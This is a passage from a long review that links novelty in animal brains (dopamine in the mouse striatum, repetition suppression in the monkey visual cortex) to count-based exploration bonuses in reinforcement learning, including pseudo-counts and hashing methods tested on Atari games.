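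The model reproduces the main patterns, but this is a weak test of it. Akiti and colleagues did not fit it to individual mice, and they kept its learning rate and discount factor fixed without trying other values. They also describe an alternative model that produces similar behaviour. In it, the tail of the striatum predicts how much the mouse still has to learn about an object, and moderate predictions encourage investigation while high ones cause avoidance. Neither model includes a sharp dip in dopamine that the recordings could confirm or rule out. In the shaping model, the predicted threat fades gradually after the encounter, which spreads the negative errors over many time steps.

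It is also unclear how far the starting value depends on novelty. Akiti and colleagues think it reflects the object's physical salience, such as its brightness or loudness. On this view, a striking object frightens a mouse while it is new because the mouse has not yet learned to lower that value.

### When a threat stands near a reward

In *Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts* (2025), Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues gave mice a conflict between avoiding a threat and getting water. A thirsty mouse left its shelter to fetch water from an arena with a "monster" at the far end. When the mouse crossed an invisible line, the monster moved back and forth with a loud noise until the mouse returned to the shelter.

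All 24 mice crossed the line the first time, and most then fled without drinking. Later that day, they turned back more and more often before reaching the line. Over the following sessions they drank more often, but still hurried back to the shelter. They seem to have learned to cope with the monster while still seeing it as a threat.

Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when the monster charged, but did not respond to water in sessions without the monster. Mice avoided a large monster more than a small one, and the large one also produced more dopamine, although the dopamine comparison included only three mice per group. In six mice, the researchers killed the dopamine neurons that supply the tail of the striatum. These mice obtained water from the first trial onwards but still hurried back to the shelter, so they had evidently noticed the monster. In other mice, a drug that slows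 the removal of dopamine from the tail of the striatum increased avoidance of the small monster. These experiments are stronger evidence than the correlations in Akiti and colleagues' study, because changing dopamine in either direction changed avoidance as expected.

Dopamine acts on two main groups of striatal neurons, which carry either D1 or D2 receptors. When Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues removed the D1 neurons from the tail of the striatum, mice avoided the monster less. Removing the D2 neurons left avoidance roughly normal on the first day, but the mice did not improve on later days. D1 neurons therefore promote avoidance, while D2 neurons help the mouse overcome it.

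The monster was new, loud and threatening, so the response to it cannot be attributed to novelty alone. The response faded over repeated sessions, but the mice were learning both that the monster would charge and that it would not hurt them. Intensity also mattered in a separate experiment in 66 mice, where louder tones raised dopamine in the tail of the striatum and lowered it towards the front, whereas water raised it almost everywhere.

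### New stimuli during fear learning

The nucleus accumbens makes up most of the ventral striatum and has an inner core and an outer shell. The recordings by Menegas and colleagues suggest that dopamine release there should not respond to a new stimulus until the animal has learned that it predicts reward. Kutlu, Cajigas Gabriel and colleagues (2025) report otherwise in *Novelty Influences Dopamine Responses to Conditioned and Unconditioned Aversive Stimuli over Extended Temporal Windows*. They used a sensor to detect dopamine release in the core while mice learned that a tone came before an electric shock to the feet.

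In one experiment, seven mice learned to expect the shock, which was then omitted on about a fifth of the trials. Dopamine rose when the missing shock was due and stayed higher afterwards than on ordinary trials. Kutlu and colleagues call the missing shock a form of novelty because they define novelty as a mismatch between prediction and outcome, which Barto and colleagues would call surprise.

An ordinary reward error could also explain this rise. If a shock is worth −1 and the mouse fully expects it, omitting it gives an error of 0 − (−1) = +1. However, dopamine also rose in response to expected shocks, for which the error should be about 0, so dopamine in the core does not seem to follow a simple reward error in this task.

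Another experiment added a new light to the tone on about a fifth of trials. Five of ten mice froze less when the light came on, and their dopamine response was larger than to the tone alone. The other five showed no reliable difference in freezing or dopamine. In the mice that froze less, even the tone alone raised dopamine, whereas in earlier experiments a tone that predicted shock lowered it. Kutlu and colleagues attribute this reversal to the novelty elsewhere in the session. They compared their results with those earlier experiments rather than with a control group, so other differences could be responsible.

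The researchers also gave mice a series of shocks 15 seconds apart, and after the tenth shock presented a light or tone that predicted nothing. In six cases the mouse turned or moved, dopamine rose, and the response to the next shock was larger than before. In three other cases the mouse did not react, and dopamine did not rise significantly.

### Can region or task explain the conflict?

Regional differences are probably not the main explanation. Menegas and colleagues placed their ventral fibres in both the core and the outer side of the shell and found no consistent difference in the response to new odours, though they warn that their method could not fully separate these areas. *Habituation of the responsiveness of mesolimbic and mesocortical dopamine transmission to taste stimuli* (De Luca, 2014) reports that new tastes raise dopamine in both the core and the shell in rats, but that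 only the shell's response weakens after a single exposure. The core can therefore respond to something new, but its response to taste does not fade with familiarity as a novelty bonus should.

Loudness is also an unlikely explanation. Kutlu and colleagues used an 85-decibel tone, but in Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues' experiment, louder tones lowered dopamine towards the front of the striatum, where the accumbens lies.

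Differences between the tasks seem more important. In Menegas and colleagues' main experiments, mice met new odours in a setting where they received water and nothing harmful. Kutlu and colleagues' lights and tones interrupted a series of shocks, and a mouse might have taken the change as a sign that the next shock would not come. Expecting to avoid a shock should raise dopamine even if novelty itself has no value. This would also fit the finding that the response to the light was larger only in mice that froze less. Menegas and colleagues similarly suggest that new surroundings, unlike new odours, raise dopamine in the ventral striatum because past experience may lead an animal to expect reward from some kinds of novelty. Presenting the same new light to mice with and without shocks would test whether the shocks explain Kutlu and colleagues' result.

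### Novelty as a measure of uncertainty

Dopamine could also encourage exploration without making novelty rewarding. In the model of Wang and colleagues, dopamine sets how much weight the striatum gives to the spread of an option's rewards. The model stores the average reward, Q, and the typical distance of rewards from that average, S, in the strength of two connections, G to the D1 neurons and N to the D2 neurons:

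Q = (G − N)/2 and S = (G + N)/2

Better-than-expected rewards mainly strengthen G and worse ones mainly strengthen N, so an option with variable rewards ends up with both connections strong. Dopamine makes D1 neurons more excitable and D2 neurons less so. Leaving out random noise, the value that guides the choice is

T = Q + λDS

where D is the dopamine level and λ sets the strength of its effect. For example, if G = 12 and N = 8, then Q = 2 and S = 10. Without dopamine the option is worth 2, and when λD = 0.5 it is worth 7.

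A constant dopamine level would make the animal favour risky options forever. A good explorer should favour options whose average reward it does not yet know well. The standard measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, S/√n, where S is the standard deviation of the option's rewards and n is the number of times the animal has tried it. If dopamine falls as 1/√n, multiplying it by S gives the standard error.

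Suppose that rewards from two options typically vary by 2 points. The animal has tried one option 25 times, with an average reward of 5, and the other 4 times, with an average of 4.5. With a weight of 1 on uncertainty, the familiar option is worth 5 + 2/5 = 5.4 and the newer one 4.5 + 2/2 = 5.5, so the animal tries the newer one again. The uncertainty term has the form of a count bonus, but it is larger for options with more variable rewards. An option that always gives the same reward soon gets almost no bonus, even if the animal has tried it only a few times.

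Wang and colleagues compared the predicted decline with earlier recordings from 58 dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area of monkeys. The monkeys saw new pictures that predicted juice with a probability of 25%, 50% or 75%. Between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds after a picture appeared, the neurons' response weakened as the picture became familiar, but did not depend on the probability of juice. Between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, the response reflected the juice the monkey had learned to expect. The same neurons could thus signal novelty first and reward later.

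The early response fits an inverse square root better than an exponential decline, but a constant plus a term proportional to n^(−0.791), where n is the presentation number, fits better still. The part that fades drops to 33% of its initial size by the fourth presentation and to 11% by the sixteenth, compared with 50% and 25% for an inverse square root. The constant means that some response remains however familiar the picture becomes, which in the model produces a permanent preference for risk. In simulated gambling tasks, the difference between the two exponents had little effect on performance.

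The model also accounts well for how people chose between two slot machines in an earlier experiment. The best version of the model combined a bonus for uncertainty with some randomness. No one recorded dopamine in these people, so the result supports the exploration strategy rather than the proposed role of dopamine.

The main unknown is where the novelty signal goes. Wang and colleagues assume that the recorded neurons probably send dopamine to the ventral striatum, but Menegas and colleagues found no response to new odours there in mice. If the signal goes to the tail of the striatum instead, the mouse experiments suggest that it would promote avoidance. Monkeys may respond to novelty differently from mice, or new pictures may have different effects from new odours. The monkeys may also have learned to expect juice from any new picture, since every picture brought juice at least a quarter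 of the time.

The model also requires a separate novelty signal for each option, and it is not known whether dopamine neurons can provide these signals. Each dopamine neuron connects to thousands of striatal neurons, so keeping the signals separate may be difficult. Wang and colleagues propose recording from several dopamine neurons at once while an animal chooses, to see whether the neurons track the novelty of different options independently.

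They also suggest testing the effect on choice directly, by briefly raising dopamine in the striatum within 0.2 seconds of showing an animal its options. If the model is right, the animal should explore more on that same choice, before it can learn from the result, and the effect should be strongest for options with variable rewards.

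## Counting what an agent has seen in Atari games

The factor 1/√n in Wang and colleagues' model of dopamine is also the standard exploration bonus in machine learning. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, proved that it works for an agent that keeps an exact count of what it has done. Exact counts fail on images, so engineers have looked for substitutes that behave like counts and tested most of them on games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console.

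### Exact counts and the square root

Strehl and Littman's algorithm, MBIE-EB (model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus), suits worlds with a limited number of states. The agent records N(s,a), the number of times it has taken action a in state s, and what happened each time. It then works out the value of every action from

Q(s,a) = R̂(s,a) + γ Σ T̂(s′|s,a) maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) + β/√N(s,a)

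R̂(s,a) is the average reward the action has brought so far, T̂(s′|s,a) is the fraction of times it led to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The constant β sets the size of the bonus. The agent always takes the action with the highest Q, and it initially assumes that every untried action has the highest possible value.

The square root comes from the statistics of averages. Suppose a slot machine pays between 0 and 1 each time and a player has played it n times. The Hoeffding bound guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that the machine's true average lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the observed one. For δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.27 after 25 plays, 0.14 after 100 and 0.07 after 400, so halving it takes four times as many plays. A player who adds the margin to each machine's average and picks the highest total will choose either a good machine or one they know too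 little about. The bonus in MBIE-EB serves the same purpose in environments where the agent can be wrong about the next state as well as the reward.

Strehl and Littman prove that, with high probability, the agent's policy is close to the best one on all but a limited number of steps. This limit grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions, whereas random exploration can take exponentially long, as in the treasure grid. The steps with a worse policy can come at any time, because the agent may not reach some part of the world until late. The guarantee is very loose. For MBIE, a close relative of the algorithm, the limit contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁶, which is 64 million when γ = 0.95.

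*Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* (Kolter and Ng, 2009) shows that a bonus that shrinks faster than 1/√N cannot offer this guarantee. Suppose one slot machine always pays 0.50 and another pays 0 or 1 at random, with a true average of 0.55. A player who already knows the steady machine well has been unlucky on the random one, averaging 0.45 over 100 plays. A bonus of 1/√100 = 0.10 raises the random machine's total to 0.55, so the player tries it again. A bonus of 1/100 raises it only to 0.46, so the player never returns to the better machine.

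Exploring less can still be sensible. Kolter and Ng's algorithm uses a bonus proportional to 1/(1 + N). They prove that it soon does almost as well as an ideal agent that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and maximises reward over a limited period. Such an agent gains nothing by learning things it will not have time to use. In Wang and colleagues' analysis, the fading part of the dopamine response shrinks at a rate between 1/√N and 1/N.

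### From a probability to a pseudo-count

In the Atari game Freeway, the player steers a chicken across a busy road. The cars are in different places each time the chicken reaches the far side, so an exact count of screens would register nearly every crossing as new. Shrinking the picture to 42 × 42 pixels and eight shades of grey hardly helps, because there are still about 10¹⁵⁹³ possible screens.

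Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replace the tally with a density model, which gives each screen a probability based on the screens so far. Let ρ be the probability of a screen just before the agent sees it, and ρ′ the probability that the model gives the same screen after learning from that sighting. If the model simply counted, and the screen had appeared N times among n screens, these probabilities would be

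ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1)

Bellemare and colleagues turn this around. They take ρ and ρ′ from the model and solve for N and n. The first equation gives n = N/ρ. Putting this into the second gives ρ′(N/ρ + 1) = N + 1, and therefore

N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

This N is the pseudo-count. It equals the true count if the model's probabilities are observed frequencies. For example, if a screen has appeared once in 100 frames, then ρ = 1/100 and ρ′ = 2/101. The numerator is 1/100 × 99/101 = 99/10,100 and the denominator is 2/101 − 1/100 = 99/10,100, so N = 1.

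A model that generalises can give a high pseudo-count to a screen the agent has never seen, as long as the agent has seen similar ones. If seeing a screen once raises the probability the model assigns to it only from 0.010 to 0.011, the screen's pseudo-count is 9.9.

The pseudo-count therefore depends on both how low a screen's probability is and how much one sighting raises it. Two screens might each have a probability of one in a million. If one sighting doubles that probability, the pseudo-count is about 1, but if it adds only 1%, the pseudo-count is about 100. This partly answers Barto and colleagues' objection to equating novelty with low probability, although their example of a vividly remembered event from years ago would still have a pseudo-count of only about 1.

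Bellemare and colleagues used CTS (context tree switching) as their density model, which predicts each pixel from some of its neighbours and multiplies the resulting probabilities. They tested it on the game Freeway, with the chicken alternately waiting for 250,000 frames and walking for 250,000. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and then rose roughly in line with the true count. It also rose slightly while the chicken was waiting, because the screens have features in common. By the end, the chicken had been at its starting position about 140,000 times and at the far side 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts were in the right order but were only a fraction of these numbers, and their ratio was wrong.

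### Prediction gain and information gain

The rise in the logarithm of the probability is the prediction gain:

PG = ln ρ′ − ln ρ

Prediction gain (PG) is a form of learning progress because it measures how much one sighting of a screen improves the model's prediction of that screen. When probabilities are small, the pseudo-count N is approximately 1/(e^PG − 1). In the example above, PG = ln(200/101) = 0.68, so the approximation gives 1.02, compared with the exact pseudo-count of 1.

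Bellemare and colleagues then prove that

IG ≤ PG ≤ 1/N and PG ≤ 1/√N

The result applies to a density model that averages many simpler models and gives more weight to those that predict well. IG, the information gain, measures how far one screen shifts these weights. Because the information gain is at most 1/N, a bonus of 1/√N is never smaller than it. Combined with Kolter and Ng's result, the theorem also implies that a reward for immediate information gain shrinks too fast to guarantee near-optimal behaviour.

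The theorem does not fully support the paper's description of curiosity and counting as "two sides of the same coin". A low pseudo-count allows a large information gain but does not guarantee one. The information is also about how often screens occur, whereas an agent needs to know what its actions do, so the theorem does not remove the noisy TV problem.

### Fifteen rooms of Montezuma's Revenge

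The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has 24 rooms full of traps, and points are so rare that most earlier agents scored close to zero. Bellemare and colleagues gave their agent a bonus of 0.05/√(N + 0.01), where N is the screen's pseudo-count. A completely new screen earns 0.5, a screen with N = 1 earns 0.05, and a screen with N = 100 earns 0.005.

The agent was a version of the deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action from the screen. It learned to pass through 15 of the rooms within 50 million frames, or about 230 hours of play. One run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames.

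The bonus was not enough by itself. With ordinary temporal-difference learning, the value of a new room spreads back roughly one step at a time, and the bonus may fade before it reaches the decisions that led there. Bellemare and colleagues therefore trained the network partly on the total reward that actually followed each action, a method called the mixed Monte Carlo update. Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues later tested the bonus and the update separately in *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017). In the hardest games, neither helped much alone, but together they produced rapid progress.

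The same bonus helped A3C, which learns its policy separately from its value estimates, much less. In Ostrovski and colleagues' comparison, A3C with CTS pseudo-counts scored 274 points in Montezuma's Revenge, while DQN with the same bonus scored 3,706. With the bonus, A3C failed to beat random play by at least 50% in 10 of 60 games, down from 15 without it.

### Neural density models

Ostrovski and colleagues replaced CTS with PixelCNN, a neural network that predicts each pixel from those above it and to its left. PixelCNN models images better, but it does not naturally meet the conditions for a pseudo-count: the model should learn from each screen exactly once and in order, its prediction gain should shrink in proportion to 1/n, and seeing a screen should never make that screen less probable.

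The researchers could meet the first condition by training the network on the screens as they arrived. They worked around the others by multiplying the prediction gain by 0.1/√n, where n is the number of training steps, and replacing negative gains with zero. The result is closer to a novelty score on a convenient scale than to a count.

DQN with PixelCNN reached a higher maximum score than DQN with CTS in 52 of 57 games. It scored 1,356 points against 82 in Venture, and 15,807 against 8,359 in Private Eye. But in Montezuma's Revenge it scored 2,514 against 3,706 for CTS, so a better model of the screen did not always produce better exploration. Both versions scored zero in Pitfall!, another game with rare rewards.

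PixelCNN's bonus also never quite disappeared, because the network kept adapting to the most recent screens. Changing rooms continued to produce a small bonus, and the agent regularly revisited one side of a room where there was nothing to gain. Novelty similarly recovers in animals as they forget. In PixelCNN the recovery was an accidental effect of training, but it seems to have helped by giving the agent landmarks to return to.

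Ostrovski and colleagues also trained agents on the bonus alone, ignoring the game's points. These agents still learned to score well. This is good evidence that the bonus can direct behaviour, though the scores also reflect the design of the games, where getting somewhere new often brings points.

### Hash codes

In *#Exploration*, Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016) returned to actual counts, but counted groups of similar screens. Their main method, SimHash, multiplies the pixel values by a table of random numbers to produce k sums, and keeps only the sign of each sum. These k signs form the screen's code. The agent counts how often each code has appeared and receives a bonus of β/√n, where n is that count.

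Similar screens tend to share a code. If two screens, treated as vectors of pixel values, are θ degrees apart, each sign in their codes matches with probability 1 − θ/180. Two screens 1 degree apart have about a 91% chance of sharing a 16-sign code, but only a 24% chance of sharing a 256-sign code.

The length of the code therefore determines what counts as new. In the game Frostbite, the average score was 3,326 with 16 signs, 4,683 with 256 and 1,117 with 512. Tang and colleagues found that the longest code picked up trivial details, so every screen seemed new and equally worth exploring. But the longest code did best in Venture, so the best length depends on the game.

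In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent using codes from raw pixels scored nothing. It scored 238 points with a code from average colours in blocks of the screen, and 75 with one from a neural network trained to compress the screen. Tang and colleagues partly blame their learning algorithm, which, unlike DQN, did not reuse old experience. They then built a code by hand from values in the game's memory, such as the room number and the player's position, and the agent reached 6,600 points.

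This handmade code also shows how a count can reward the wrong thing. When Tang and colleagues added enemy positions to the code, the agent scored 1,672 after 1,000 rounds of training, compared with 5,661 without them. The agent stood at a distance and watched the enemies move, because each new position counted as a new state. This was a noisy-TV problem, even though the enemies mattered to the player's survival. Replacing the enemy positions with random numbers raised the score to 3,112. Random numbers may have done less harm because they gave the agent no reason to prefer rooms with enemies.

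To save computation, Tang and colleagues stored the counts in a structure similar to a counting Bloom filter. It divides each code by six large prime numbers and uses each remainder as an address in a separate table. Each sighting adds 1 at all six addresses. The smallest of the six numbers is used as the count, because other codes that share an address can only make a number too high. An ordinary list of codes gave similar scores but took 2.7 times as much computation.

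### Counts from the successor representation

An agent can also get a count from the successor representation, which Dayan introduced in 1993. For each starting state, it lists how often the agent expects to visit every state, with later visits discounted. The agent learns these numbers by temporal-difference learning, as it does values. The numbers for a starting state add up to the value that state would have if every step earned a reward of 1. Once learning is complete, this sum is 1/(1 − γ) for every starting state, or 20 when γ = 0.95.

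Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2018), in *Count-Based Exploration with the Successor Representation*, use the total before it reaches its final value. The lists start at zero, so a low total suggests that the agent has rarely visited the state. The bonus is β divided by the total. For a state that always leads back to itself, with a learning rate of 0.1, the total is 0.1 after one visit, 1.0 after ten and 7.9 after a hundred. With β = 1, the bonus falls from 10 to 1.0 and then to 0.13, and eventually settles at 0.05.

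The total depends on where a state leads as well as on how often the agent has visited it. If the next state is already fully familiar, with a total of 20, a single visit raises the new state's total to 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 × 20) = 2, and its bonus is 0.5. The agent therefore gets a much smaller bonus for a new state that leads straight back to familiar ones than for a new state that leads to other new ones.

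Machado and colleagues support the link to counting with a theorem about a simplified version of the representation. For a state visited n times, 1 + γ minus the total lies between γ/(n + 1) − γ²/(1 − γ) and γ/(n + 1). When γ = 0.95, this range is about 18 wide, while the part that depends on n never exceeds 0.95. The theorem explains the idea but is too loose to predict much about real agents. Their measurements are more convincing. In RiverSwim, a small test world with six states, the total for each state grew steadily with the number of visits to it.

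In RiverSwim, an agent can collect an easy reward of 5 at one end or try to reach a much larger but harder reward at the other. Over 5,000 steps, an ordinary agent earned 24,770 on average, or almost 5 per step. With the bonus it earned 1.2 million, compared with about 3.3 million for MBIE. *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises the total with the bonus to about 3.0 million by using a version of the representation that also takes rewards into account. In a second test world, SixArms, the newer version also earned more on average, but the results varied too much to show a reliable difference.

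For Atari games, Machado and colleagues used a neural network that learned the successor representation, predicted the next screen and estimated values. The table compares average scores after 100 million frames. The "new network" without a bonus has the same layers for estimating values, but lacks the parts that learn the successor representation and predict the next screen.

| Game | DQN, no bonus | New network, no bonus | New network, successor bonus | CTS pseudo-counts | PixelCNN pseudo-counts |
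|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 32 | 30 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Gravitar | 119 | 1,078 | 457 | 200 | 275 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 1,395 | 2,942 | 1,672 |
| Private Eye | 1,447 | 113 | 104 | 33 | 14,386 |
| Solaris | 783 | 2,245 | 1,890 | 1,147 | 2,279 |
| Venture | 4 | 1,220 | 1,349 | 0 | 856 |

The successor bonus made a large difference only in Montezuma's Revenge. In Gravitar and Solaris, the new network did better without it. The full agent's gains over plain DQN came mostly from the network and the mixed Monte Carlo update, so that comparison alone would overstate the effect of the bonus.

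### Coin flips that estimate a count

*Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2023) estimates counts without density models or codes. Each visit to a state triggers a fair coin flip that gives +1 or −1, and a neural network is trained to predict the result from the state. Because the flips are random, the network's best prediction is the average of all the flips for that state. This average tends to get closer to zero as the number of flips grows.

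The average squared has an exact relationship to the count. Write the flips as c₁ to cₙ and their average as z. Then

E[z²] = E[(c₁ + … + cₙ)²]/n² = n/n² = 1/n

Multiplying out the square gives n terms cᵢ², each equal to 1, and products of two different flips, which average zero. With one flip, z² is always 1. With two flips, z is 0 half the time and +1 or −1 otherwise, so z² averages 1/2.

A single coin gives a poor estimate, so the program flips several at every visit and averages the squares. Suppose it uses four coins and the agent has visited a state three times. One coin has come up −1 every time, and each of the others has come up +1 twice and −1 once. The averages are −1, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3, their squares add up to 4/3, and dividing by four gives 1/3, the inverse of the true count. Other sequences of flips could give higher or lower estimates. The bonus is the square root of the estimate,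 or about 1/√N.

The network can be of any kind and can learn from the same experience repeatedly, which a density model for pseudo-counts should not do. Lobel and colleagues also trained the network more often on rare states and added a second network with fixed random weights, which makes new states start with a pseudo-count of about 1. Without the second network, an unfamiliar state might produce an output near zero, which would wrongly mark it as very familiar.

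The researchers checked the counts on pictures of a 42 × 42 grid, where they knew how many times each square had been visited. After 100,000 steps, the coin-flip network's bonuses were close to the correct values. PixelCNN gave the same bonus to squares with one visit and squares with 25. Random network distillation, which rewards errors in predicting a random network's output, ranked the squares more accurately than PixelCNN did, but its bonus fell faster than 1/√N for familiar squares.

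More accurate counts helped most when the world was unpredictable. On the grid, coin-flip counts and random network distillation performed similarly until the researchers made the agent's moves partly random, and then coin-flip counts did better. Coin-flip counts also did better in six of nine tasks with a simulated robot arm and tied in one.

### What happened when everyone used the same agent

Papers on exploration often combined a new bonus with a better learning algorithm or longer training. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) instead trained every agent for 200 million frames with Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, and changed only the exploration method. They compared pseudo-counts from CTS and PixelCNN with two prediction-error bonuses, random noise in the network's weights, and occasional random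 actions.

The bonuses helped in Montezuma's Revenge, where random actions did poorly. Pseudo-counts from CTS, the oldest of the bonuses, scored about 5,000 points and matched the newer ones. But in five of the six hard games, the bonuses did no better than random actions, and in Gravitar random actions did clearly better than the other methods. Games such as Gravitar had seemed to need special exploration because the original DQN played them badly, but a stronger learner could manage them without it.

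Bonuses also hurt performance in easier games. In the benchmark's set of five games originally meant for training, of which only Freeway is hard to explore, pseudo-counts lowered the score in every game except Seaquest, probably because the agent pursued novelty at the expense of points. Ali Taïga and colleagues had tuned the bonuses only on Montezuma's Revenge, so tuning them for each game might have reduced the harm. However, a method that needs such tuning is less useful for an unfamiliar task. The benchmark also tested random network distillation's bonus without other techniques that had contributed to the method's best published scores.

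Lobel and colleagues later repeated the comparison on Montezuma's Revenge, and all the bonuses, including their own, again performed similarly. Differences appeared only after they made the game more random, when agents using coin-flip counts earned more reward than agents using random network distillation. This suggests that the standard game was a poor test of how well a bonus measures novelty. The size of the bonus also remains a problem. *VDSC* (2024), which still uses SimHash counts, notes that a bonus can distort the true reward and that its scale needs careful tuning.

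### Statistics, compression and a little psychology

These methods came from several fields, as the papers' references show. MBIE-EB comes from statistics and learning theory, particularly confidence intervals and earlier work on slot machines. The pseudo-count adds ideas from data compression, in which probable data need shorter codes. Tang and colleagues took SimHash and Bloom filters from computer science, and coin-flip counts use a textbook fact about the variance of an average.

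Bellemare and colleagues say they were inspired by research on intrinsic motivation, a term from psychology, but the work they cite is mostly about machines and robots. Their references, like those of Tang, Ostrovski, Lobel and their colleagues, include neither recordings from animals' brains nor Kakade and Dayan's theory of dopamine bonuses. The "Dopamine" that Lobel and colleagues cite is a software library. Any similarity between the bonus curve and repetition suppression in the visual cortex is not the result of engineers copying the brain.

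Dayan and Kakade, who proposed the dopamine bonus, provide a closer connection. Dayan also invented the successor representation, and Kakade formulated the standard of efficient exploration that Strehl and Littman prove MBIE-EB meets.

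## Familiarity in the monkey visual cortex and the search for new objects

Like a count bonus, the response of some neurons in a monkey's visual cortex shrinks when the monkey sees a picture for the second time. Jaegle and colleagues compare this repetition suppression to a pseudo-count and propose that it helps animals explore. Experiments have tested how close the resemblance is and which parts of the brain make a monkey look for new things.

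### What a single viewing changes

The neurons are in the inferotemporal cortex. *Neural correlates of visual learning and object representation in inferior temporal lobe* (Eldridge and Sugase-Miyamoto, 2025) places this area at the top of the brain's pathway for identifying objects. Its neurons tend to respond to particular combinations of features, so different pictures excite different sets of neurons. The area sends signals to the perirhinal cortex, which is important for recognising familiar things.

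People can look at thousands of photographs for a few seconds each and later tell accurately which ones they have seen. Any signal behind this ability has to be specific to each picture and outlast the viewing. Jaegle and colleagues report that repetition suppression meets both conditions. After a single viewing of a picture, neurons fire less in response to that particular picture, and the effect lasts from several minutes to hours.

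The same neurons also identify the picture, so a change in their firing could make one picture look like another. A hypothetical example with two neurons shows how the brain might avoid this. Suppose picture A, when new, produces 10 spikes in neuron 2 and 20 in neuron 1, while picture B produces 20 in neuron 2 and 10 in neuron 1. Seeing a picture once reduces both neurons' responses to it by 10%, so the second time A is shown it produces 18 spikes in neuron 1 and 9 in neuron 2, and B produces 9 and 18. Neuron 1 still fires twice as much as neuron 2 for A and half as much for B, so the ratio still identifies the picture. The total has fallen from 30 to 27, so a cell that adds up the spikes and compares the total with a threshold of 28.5 can distinguish new pictures from familiar ones.

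On a graph with one neuron on each axis, each response is an arrow. Its direction identifies the picture, and its length, which falls from 22.4 to 20.1, indicates novelty. The direction stays the same only if both responses shrink by the same proportion. If each neuron lost five spikes instead, A would produce 15 and 5, and the arrow would point in a new direction. According to Jaegle and colleagues, the real effect is roughly proportional.

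### Predicting what a monkey will remember

In *Single-exposure visual memory judgments are reflected in inferotemporal cortex*, Meyer and Rust (2018) tested whether this signal could account for a monkey's judgements of familiarity. Two monkeys looked at each photograph for 0.4 seconds, then moved their eyes up or down to report whether it was new or familiar. Each photograph appeared only twice, at average intervals ranging from 4.5 seconds to 4.8 minutes. The table shows how often the monkeys called a photograph familiar.

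| Photograph | Monkey 1 | Monkey 2 |
|---|---|---|
| New | 13% | 7% |
| Repeated after 4.5 seconds | 98% | 94% |
| Repeated after 2.4 minutes | 46% | 76% |
| Repeated after 4.8 minutes | 27% | 54% |

Meyer and Rust recorded from 799 neurons in the monkey visual cortex. When a photograph was repeated immediately, the neurons fired about 11% less on average than they had the first time. The drop was smaller after longer delays, and larger in the monkey with the better memory.

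The researchers then tried to predict the monkeys' forgetting from the neurons alone. One method added up all the spikes, as in the two-neuron example. The other gave more weight to neurons that distinguished new from familiar photographs well. On their scale, 100% means a perfect prediction, and 0% means a prediction no better than a curve that drops in a single step and has the same average accuracy. The simple total scored 83% and the weighted total 94%. The simple total underestimated how much the monkeys remembered after long delays, because about half the neurons carried little useful information about familiarity. Adding up the spikes of only the best 400 neurons scored 91%.

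No single session provided enough neurons, so Meyer and Rust combined sessions in which the monkeys had seen different photographs. They also chose the number of neurons that best matched each set of judgements, so the scores show that the neurons predict how memory declines with time, rather than how good it is overall. Each monkey's own neurons predicted its forgetting better than the other monkey's neurons did, which shows that this adjustment could not make all data fit equally well. But they did not alter the neurons' firing, so the experiment does not prove that the monkeys relied on it.

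### How far the resemblance to a pseudo-count goes

Jaegle and colleagues point out that a novelty signal for exploration has to generalise in two ways. A monkey searching a tree for fruit should recognise a branch it has already tried, even from a different angle. It should also treat a new leaf as fairly familiar, because it has seen many similar leaves. Pseudo-counts generalise to similar screens, and repetition suppression also transfers partly to pictures that resemble the original, for example in shape or in the position of an object.

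Jannuzi, Hacker and colleagues (2025) measured this transfer in *Sharpened Visual Memory Representations Are Reflected in Inferotemporal Cortex*. They gave two monkeys a similar memory task that included look-alikes, such as two different photographs of the same kind of object. They used an artificial network modeled on the inferotemporal cortex to measure how different the two photographs were, from 0 for identical to about 1 for unrelated. If memory followed visual similarity, a monkey with otherwise perfect memory would mistake a look-alike with a difference of 0.25 for a repeat 75% of the time. The monkeys made fewer mistakes than this rule predicts, and so did a program that estimated familiarity from the total firing in the inferotemporal cortex.

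Repetition suppression therefore generalises to similar pictures, but more narrowly than visual similarity would suggest. Jannuzi and colleagues found the same narrowing in the hippocampus, and it did not appear measurably earlier there. Transfer to similar pictures is only weak evidence for a link with pseudo-counts specifically, because Tang and colleagues' hash codes also group similar screens together. The width of the transfer is more informative, but it depends on the density model rather than the pseudo-count formula.

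A clearer difference is that the bonus doesn't account for forgetting. A bonus of 1/√n depends only on the number of visits, so it is 29% smaller on the second visit than on the first, whether five seconds or five minutes have passed. In Meyer and Rust's monkeys, most of the suppression wore off within minutes. Zhang, Bromberg-Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Surprise and recency in novelty detection in the primate brain*, showed two monkeys some of the same abstract patterns on up to five days. Neurons that responded strongly to new patterns responded to the repeated ones less and less over each day, then partly recovered by the next session. Their responses to the repeated patterns never fell quite as low as their responses to patterns the monkeys had seen more than 1,000 times.

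Individual neurons also learned at different speeds, and those that changed most within a day tended to recover most by the next. An agent with a single count per state tracks familiarity at only one speed. A mixture of fast and slow neurons could let an animal lose interest in something for an afternoon without treating it as permanently familiar. *CNeuroMod-THINGS, a densely-sampled fMRI dataset for visual neuroscience* reports a similar recovery in people, with widespread suppression in the visual cortex when a picture returned within the same session but much less when it returned in a later one.

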